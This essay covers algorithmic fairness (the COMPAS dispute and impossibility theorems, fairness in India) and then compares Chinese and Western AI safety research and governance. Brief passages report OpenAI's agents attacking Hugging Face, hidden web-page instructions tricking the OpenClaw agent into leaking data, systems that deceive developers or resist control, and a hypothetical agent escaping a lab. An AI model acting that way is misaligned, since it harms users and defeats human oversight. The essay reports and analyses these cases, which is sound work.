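The woman whose bank refused her a loan might also ask whether its model is fair to people like her. *Algorithmic fairness* is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly. Researchers at first treated these questions much like other engineering problems. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe how a paper would usually choose one mathematical definition of fairness, then look for a system that was both accurate and fair by that definition. In a 2016 dispute over court software, two such definitions conflicted.

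### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe made COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the software was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the details. The journalists obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They treated a new arrest as reoffending, and any score of 5 or more as a higher-risk rating. Their counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

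| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the two middle rows because its criterion was *error rate balance*, which requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where 63% and 59% are fairly close. Its criterion was *predictive parity*, which requires a higher-risk rating to be right equally often in both groups. The company "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias, according to *Response to ProPublica* by Equivant, which now sells the Northpointe software. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp accused ProPublica of faulty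 statistics. They preferred a third criterion, *calibration*, which requires each score to mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

ProPublica's statistics hold up fairly well. The gap between the groups remained when the journalists raised the cut-off from 5, which some critics thought too low, to 8. Criminal records don't explain all of the gap either. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

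In its reply to the company, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of higher-risk ratings were correct for each group. By then the two sides agreed on most of the figures but not on which ones measured fairness.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from Northpointe's criterion. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates higher risk.

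In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool catches (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct higher-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong ratings. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend then gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or identifies no reoffenders. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool rates 350 of them higher risk, along with 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool rates 140 of them higher risk, along with 60 of the 800 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 7.5%.

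A developer could change the tool so that it wrongly rated 30% of non-reoffenders in the second group as higher-risk too. That group would then have 240 wrong higher-risk ratings and the 140 correct ones. A higher-risk rating would be right 70% of the time in the first group and 37% of the time in the second. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take the rating less seriously for the second group.

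*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. The paper requires the scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score for reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

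The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If y is less than 1, then x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p. If y equals 1, x must be 0, and the predictions are perfect.

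Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates across the groups or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

### Choosing a criterion

The theorem is neutral. People in any country can check its algebra, whether they want to abolish prisons or lengthen sentences. In the substitution test, the percentages in the table also stay true whoever reads them, but "COMPAS is fair" can change from true to false when the criterion changes. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

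Some reasons for choosing a criterion are still better than others. One argument for calibration is that a judge should be able to treat two people with the same score alike, and one for balance is that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score because of their group. The purpose of the score also matters. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool that helps decide which offenders should receive support, and being wrongly rated high risk by that tool may benefit an offender. She also cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio plays the same role as M/F in the decision about releasing a model.

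Mathematics can show the consequences of each choice. Suppose Broward County wanted the false positive rate for black defendants to match that for white defendants, with a higher-risk rating right 59% of the time in both groups. COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. If both groups instead had the error rates that white defendants have now, Chouldechova's identity implies that a higher-risk rating would be right about 70% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks that letting these percentages differ may be the best option in some cases, and suggests separate cut-offs for the two groups as one way to do it. But two people with the same score could then receive different ratings because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

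The base rates are uncertain because, as in LaCroix's policing example, the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the records will show base rates of 40% and 30%. The theorem would still be true of the arrests, but the difference in base rates that created the conflict would come from policing. Whether this happened in Broward County is a factual question, but it cannot be answered from the arrest records.

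### What abstraction leaves out

Selbst and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than which formula to choose. Programmers value *abstraction*, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs so that others can reuse it without knowing the rest. Selbst and colleagues accept that computer science needs abstraction, but think it removes much of what determines whether a decision is fair.

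Among other things, it removes the judge, who may ignore the software's advice. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 30% of non-reoffenders as higher risk in each of two groups, which satisfies half of ProPublica's criterion. If judges detain 90% of those people in one group and 50% in the other, they will lock up 27% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 15% of the second's, even though the tool's ratings still satisfy that half of the criterion.

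Formulas based on outcomes also leave out reasons and procedures. In the United States, an employer can legally fire a worker for stealing but not because of his race, and a table of outcomes would record both firings the same way. American regulators have a guideline that one group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of another's. Researchers turned this into a formula for fairness, but in law it is only the first step, after which the employer can argue that its hiring test was necessary for the job.

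Selbst and colleagues think that when definitions of fairness conflict, the choice between them has to depend on the social setting. A company that wrongly passes a weak applicant at the first stage of hiring loses only the time for an interview, so it may worry more about rejecting good applicants. A court may worry most about detaining people who would not have reoffended.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" goes too far in calling it a category error to apply "fair" to a tool apart from its setting. If a list of possible jurors omits one neighbourhood, people can reasonably call the list unfair before any trial begins. The paper is right, though, that a fair tool does not guarantee a fair result, just as a fair jury list does not guarantee a fair trial.

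### Fairness in India

The COMPAS dispute was about American courts, so it shows that the meaning of "fair" depends on values, but not that it varies between cultures. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) address cultural variation in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. They found that only one of the 138 papers at the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020 dealt substantially with a non-Western setting. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and studied how Indian institutions use AI.

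One failed assumption was that each record describes one person. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer surveys on women's behalf. One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to be biased against them. Suppose 100 women and 100 men borrow money, and 90 of the women and 80 of the men repay. If 40 of the women who repay borrowed in a man's name, the records will show 50 of 60 women repaying (83%) and 120 of 140 men (86%). A bank could calculate any fairness measure correctly from these records and still conclude that men are the better borrowers.

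The relevant groups differ too. American research mostly examines race and gender, while in India caste and religion also matter, and a surname can reveal either. Postcodes are less informative than in America because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side. Signs of wealth vary even within India; one researcher said a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks out the richest person in a village. Copying a remedy can also fail. Police in eight Indian states used a Western face recognition system retrained on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias, but most such stars have fair skin.

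These failures mainly concern facts. Bankers would want to know who repaid their loans, whatever their values. India's *reservations* come closer to a difference in values. These constitutional quotas set aside places for Dalits (the people lowest in the caste hierarchy), Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other groups. Nearly all the interviewees discussed them as a way to make algorithms fair. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has banned various quotas. A quota resembles *statistical parity*, which requires a system to select the same share of each group. Chouldechova had rejected that criterion as hard to justify for predicting crime, though she thought it suited university admissions. A developer who brought an American admissions tool to India might therefore have to replace its definition of fairness as well as its data.

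This is better evidence about Indian law than about what Indians think is fair. The interviewees were experts chosen for their work with marginalised groups, a third of them lived abroad, and nobody asked a comparable group of Americans the same questions. Sambasivan and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from an experiment with children in seven countries. In all of them, including India and the United States, children came to dislike getting less than another child. Children in the West were more likely to dislike getting *more*. People in different cultures may therefore share only part of their idea of fairness.

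### How far the parallel with alignment holds

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) called problems of fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems", because both arise when people try to turn complex human goals into instructions for a machine. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses *debiasing* as a small example of a dispute about alignment targets. Software that learns word associations from text may place "receptionist" closer to "female" than to "male". In a well-known experiment, researchers removed that association but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

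"Aligned", like "fair", can be measured in ways that conflict, as Jha and colleagues argued about reliability, social harm and takeover. When a system affects several people, aligning it is also a problem of social choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF largely sidesteps this problem. A written constitution doesn't remove the choice either, because words such as "harmful" and "biased" have several reasonable readings, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out.

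The parallel is weaker for failures that nearly everyone would recognise. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they failed by the standards of both the developer and the victim. Algorithmic fairness has such failures too. If a bug shuffled the scores among Broward County's black defendants, that group's false positive rate would rise from 45% to 59%, its false negative rate would rise from 28% to 41%, and the share of higher-risk ratings that were right would fall from 63% to 51%. Northpointe and ProPublica would both want the bug fixed. Alignment research probably deals with more failures of this kind, because it also studies systems that deceive their developers or resist control.

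Technical progress also affects the two kinds of conflict differently. Suppose a better risk tool has a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates fall from 30% and 7.5% to 10% and 2.5%, so the gap shrinks from 22.5 points to 7.5. With perfect prediction it disappears, because ProPublica and Northpointe agreed about what the software should predict. The two teams who disagree about jokes at a king's expense have no such agreement, so better prediction would not settle their dispute. (Statistical parity is closer to their case, since a perfect tool would still rate 50% of one group and 20% of the other higher risk.)

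Alignment also has no impossibility theorem that covers the whole field as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers risk scores. Großmann cites results by Agarwal and others showing that no practical general procedure can verify an alignment property for every possible input. Spizzirri lists similar results by Yao, who describes alignment as resting on a "fundamental logical contradiction". But these theorems start from a fixed property and show how hard it is to check, so the frank team and the respectful team would face the same difficulty. They are also about the worst case, and Großmann accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to check. The closest counterpart he cites to the fairness theorems is Eckersley's 2018 argument, based on social choice theory, that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. That argument concerns what goal to give a system, and has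 little bearing on how a network adds two numbers or why an agent runs past a coin.

Work can continue even when measures really do conflict. Großmann discusses two proposals for how to proceed. Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives together without resolving them, while Gabriel and Keeling would align systems with principles that come from a fair process. He replies that managing a conflict still takes value judgments, and that somebody has to define a fair process. Both replies are right, but courts are in the same position when they use a risk score, and Broward County could at least have published the error rates it was prepared to accept.

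The lesson from India also applies to alignment testing. Interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that slurs such as "pariah" and "junglee" are common online in India. A developer who tests a chatbot against an American list of slurs may truthfully report that it avoided 99% of them, but an Indian ministry would learn little from that figure about whether the chatbot insults people over their caste.

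## Whether Chinese and Western researchers have converged

A list of slurs from one country may be of little use for testing AI models in another, but other faults might look the same wherever people test for them. One way to find out is to compare research from the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI models and whose governments disagree about free speech, courts and the role of a ruling party. If researchers in both countries work on the same problems and get the same results, perhaps those problems do not depend on culture.

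In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed a Shanghai AI Laboratory study that tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that safety research in China and the United States seemed similar "despite different political systems and cultures". Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) urges caution because the Chinese state also counts political control as safety. Clark was writing about tests for dangerous capabilities and Colville mostly about what a chatbot may tell its users, so both could be right.

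### Methods and failures

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, groups the field's aims under four "RICE" principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Controllability means that people can oversee a system's actions and intervene, and ethicality means that the system upholds human norms and values. Western researchers would find little to dispute in this list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which updates the 2025 agenda after a meeting of participants from 13 countries, also covers robustness, interpretability and control.

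Chinese researchers study many of the same failures as Western researchers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most capable models. Their subjects included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

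The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing such risks in July 2025. In it, a *yellow line* is an early warning and a *red line* marks an unacceptable risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. A laboratory in California could repeat these tests and should get similar scores, even if it would have drawn the lines elsewhere.

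AI agents are a more everyday example. In March 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency team warned people about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the dangers included hidden instructions in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data, and mistakes about what the user wants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also prioritises defences against hidden instructions. People in China and the United States would be equally angry if an agent leaked their passwords.

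### What the model should conform to

Researchers agree less about alignment targets. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, much current safety research in practice takes alignment to mean ensuring that AI "behaves as intended". People with opposite intentions can all accept this definition. The document's glossary adds goals and values to behaviour but does not specify whose. RICE similarly refers to "human norms and values" without specifying which humans.

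The Singapore document was also written in a way that favours agreement. Its writers revised it several times in response to participants' comments, aiming to gather points of broad consensus, and they left out policy research. They would probably have dropped a topic that divided Chinese and American participants. The document is therefore good evidence of a shared list of problems, but weak evidence of how much disagreement there is outside that list.

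Some scientists have gone further and agreed on particular targets. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and other countries. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 signed a statement supporting red lines for AI and research on systems that are safe by design. Red lines depend on values, because someone has to judge which outcomes are unacceptable. But people who disagree about whether a model should praise or mock the government can still agree that it should never help make a biological weapon.

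Chinese developers also have to satisfy a content standard that puts violations of socialist core values first among its risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which some Western analysts took as a sign of convergence. Colville points out that ten of the 17 also contributed to the content standard, and infers that by "safety" the companies probably meant mainly what the standard covers. The overlap is not enough to support this inference, because a company cannot legally launch a chatbot in China until it has met the regulator's requirements, and so has a strong commercial reason to help write them, whatever its engineers worry about. The overlap does show that the same companies deal with both kinds of safety.

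The evidence for a difference in emphasis is stronger. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in the Chinese industry as focused mainly on existing problems, such as American restrictions on chips, the registration of models and content compliance. According to Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), China's early AI rules were meant to stop the technology from disrupting the state's control of information. Regulators later used the same tools to address risks that also worry people elsewhere, by labeling AI-generated content, restricting companion chatbots and developing safeguards for agents.

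China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, combines these concerns. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided its drafting, but the framework is not binding (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. A Western regulator could apply the same three criteria. A third version followed in September 2026.

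The same term can refer to different problems in China and the West. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "information integrity" among the most pressing risks, along with criminal misuse and failures of critical systems. Suppose one video shows a minister announcing a resignation that never happened, and another shows a real protest that officials have called a rumour. Chinese and American regulators would probably both treat the first video as a threat to information integrity. A Chinese regulator might treat the second the same way, while an American one might say that removing it was the threat. A week after the cybersecurity team's warning about OpenClaw, China's Ministry of State Security published its own, which mentioned the spread of misinformation. Whether an American would share the ministry's concern depends largely on which kind of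 video it had in mind.

Researchers can differ in priorities without differing in values. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a Chinese state-affiliated research institute accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought such an escape was unlikely in the near term. Many Western researchers have made the same judgment about probability. The World Internet Conference report describes the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe as insufficiently understood. This is not a purely Chinese view, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work with Zeng Yi of Renmin University.

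### Living with machines

Zeng and his colleagues also call for *co-alignment*, in which people and AI systems adjust to each other and eventually form a symbiotic society. Researchers usually assume that people have the values and the machine has to conform to them. Under co-alignment, people would keep the final say, but the systems would need something like empathy, so that they considered people's well-being without being told to.

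Suppose people use a chatbot every day for five years, and surveys show that their agreement with its opinions about how to care for elderly parents rises from 60% of questions to 85%, although the chatbot has not changed. Someone who thinks only the machine should adapt may suspect manipulation. Someone who favours co-alignment might be pleased, or might object that only the people adjusted. The surveys alone cannot show who is right, because the two disagree about how people and machines ought to influence each other.

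This is a difference in framing, but not clearly one between China and the West. Some researchers in the United States also want alignment to work in both directions, and Zeng shares a fear common among Western researchers. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. His group also builds familiar kinds of tests, such as the benchmark of frontier risks in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

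### Deciding whether a model passed

Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, for exchange programmes that help to preserve Uyghur culture. Each model's developer had either signed the safety pledge or helped to draft the content standard. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and wrote that the government was working hard to protect the traditions of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's own. Sample test questions associated with the Chinese standard treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity, so a Chinese examiner might pass Zhipu's and DeepSeek's answers but hesitate over Qwen3's. Colville regards the question as innocent and would presumably prefer Qwen3's answer. One question to three models is a small test, but it shows how examiners in different countries can disagree about whether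 a model should have refused.

Verdicts can also differ when people agree about the harm. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the red and yellow lines of an updated version of the Shanghai framework to models whose weights anyone can download. These lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, they want tests before release to trigger precautions earlier than for a closed model. But they also consider the benefits of openness, such as spreading power beyond a few countries and laboratories. A country that relies heavily on open models would lose more if nobody released the weights, so its regulator might accept a higher probability of misuse than a regulator elsewhere. Similarly, a country short of doctors might accept more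 risk from a medical chatbot.

Chinese experts have also objected to American control over deciding which models are acceptable. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours exchanges on testing methods and incident reports. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She could accept every score from an American test and still object to an American agency deciding which scores a model needs.

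### How much agreement proves

Chinese and Western researchers agree most about methods and technical failures. How far this supports neutrality depends on whether they would have agreed without reading each other's work. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently proved versions of the same theorem about hard computational problems, which is excellent evidence that the theorem does not depend on politics. Alignment has no obvious example of this kind, because researchers in Beijing can read a paper from Berkeley on the day it appears.

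Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that two communities would converge with probability 0.9 if alignment problems were neutral, and with probability 0.2 if the problems depended on values that differ between the two societies. Convergence then favours neutrality by

0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 to 1.

Someone who began with a 50% belief in neutrality should raise it to about 82%. But if the communities share papers, tests and people, they might converge with probability 0.7 even when the problems are not neutral. The ratio is then

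0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3 to 1,

and the same person should move only to about 56%.

When researchers share sources, disagreement is more informative. On these figures, its probability is 0.1 if the problems are culture-neutral and 0.3 if they are not, so it is evidence against neutrality by a ratio of 3 to 1. If Chinese and American researchers have read the same papers and still disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone find a Uyghur cultural programme, differences in what they have read are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

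Chinese and Western researchers share a great deal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and the British AI safety institute, along with the Peking University survey. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line as an extension of assessment frameworks such as the scaling policy of Anthropic, an American company. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework prescribes two benchmarks from American organisations, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a Chinese association founded in February 2025 describes itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

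These texts also share contributors, so their agreement partly reflects the same people repeating their own views. Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, and his colleague Oskar Galeev was one of its lead writers. Their names also come first on the framework on open weights. Stephen Casper of Harvard, another lead writer of the Consensus, commented on that framework. A third lead writer, Sören Mindermann, advised the chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on both that report and the Consensus.

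Concordia AI is also the source of much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese safety research. Its stated mission includes global preparedness for catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff have every reason to report accurately, but an organisation with this mission will naturally notice a Chinese paper on loss of control before one on detecting insults to officials.

Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, analysed 60 years of abstracts from AI research in general. Between 2000 and 2010 Chinese researchers' topics tended to lag behind American ones, and since then the two countries' topics have become more alike. That looks like imitation, although researchers who started later might also have run into the same problems later. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) tested a theory that latecomers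 copy successful organisations. It found that the two countries' patterns of collaboration were converging, but also that Chinese authors had written over 70% of China's AI papers without foreign partners, and concluded that learning from abroad played a secondary role. However, a team with no foreign members can still take its question from a foreign paper. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of topics or citations for safety research alone.

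Shared sources weaken arguments from a common agenda much more than arguments from a repeated result. For example, laboratories in Shanghai and California might give the same model the same 1,000 biology questions and both report that it answered 700 correctly. The questions' American origin would be no reason to doubt that score. But because the Shanghai laboratory borrowed the test, its choice would be only weak evidence that Chinese researchers would have measured danger this way on their own.

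A result is more persuasive when the community reporting it had some reason not to want it. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* compares two assessments of how safe models are. Concordia AI scored 47 models on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, while the research organisation FAR.AI tried to break models' safeguards. Both found the models from OpenAI and Anthropic hardest to misuse, those from Google and xAI easier, and Chinese models easier still. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, had no patriotic motive to rank Chinese models last, and it published the result in Chinese as well as English. The two organisations hosted a workshop together in Shanghai in 2026, but this would hardly explain why both ranked the developers in the same order. Their agreement is good evidence of how well the models resist the misuses they tested. As far as the comparison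 describes them, neither assessment scored political content, where a Chinese regulator might well have ranked Chinese models first.

A problem can depend on values even if two communities arrive at it independently. Two communities that had never heard of each other might both study how to keep models from helping with biological weapons because both think mass death is terrible.

### What the governments announced

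Governments have less reason than researchers to copy each other's agendas, and rivals have some reason not to. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects. In November, he said the two sides expected to exchange advice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

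The two governments did not agree on a name for their dialogue. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after a term President Trump prefers. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but its spokesmen kept referring to artificial intelligence. This may not matter much, because officials can warn each other about an escaped agent without agreeing on terminology.

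The list of fears suggests that both governments see loss of control and weapons as dangers, but it is weaker evidence that they reached this view separately. Both had watched OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face two months earlier, and Chinese policy experts cite many of the same documents as Western experts do. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy institute, used the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing AI's risks had become a global issue.

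The announcements leave open the harder questions of whose judgment should be in command and what a model ought to tell its users. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House also did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger for the channel would be an agent that breaks into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments could probably accept these triggers.

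But suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in California and posts 50,000 messages on Chinese websites, using accounts it opened normally. The messages accurately describe a strike Chinese newspapers have not reported. The agent has not broken into anything, and no hospital has closed. The Chinese government would probably consider this a serious incident and expect a warning. The US government might agree that the agent was out of control and want to stop it, but still refuse to treat the messages themselves as a harm.
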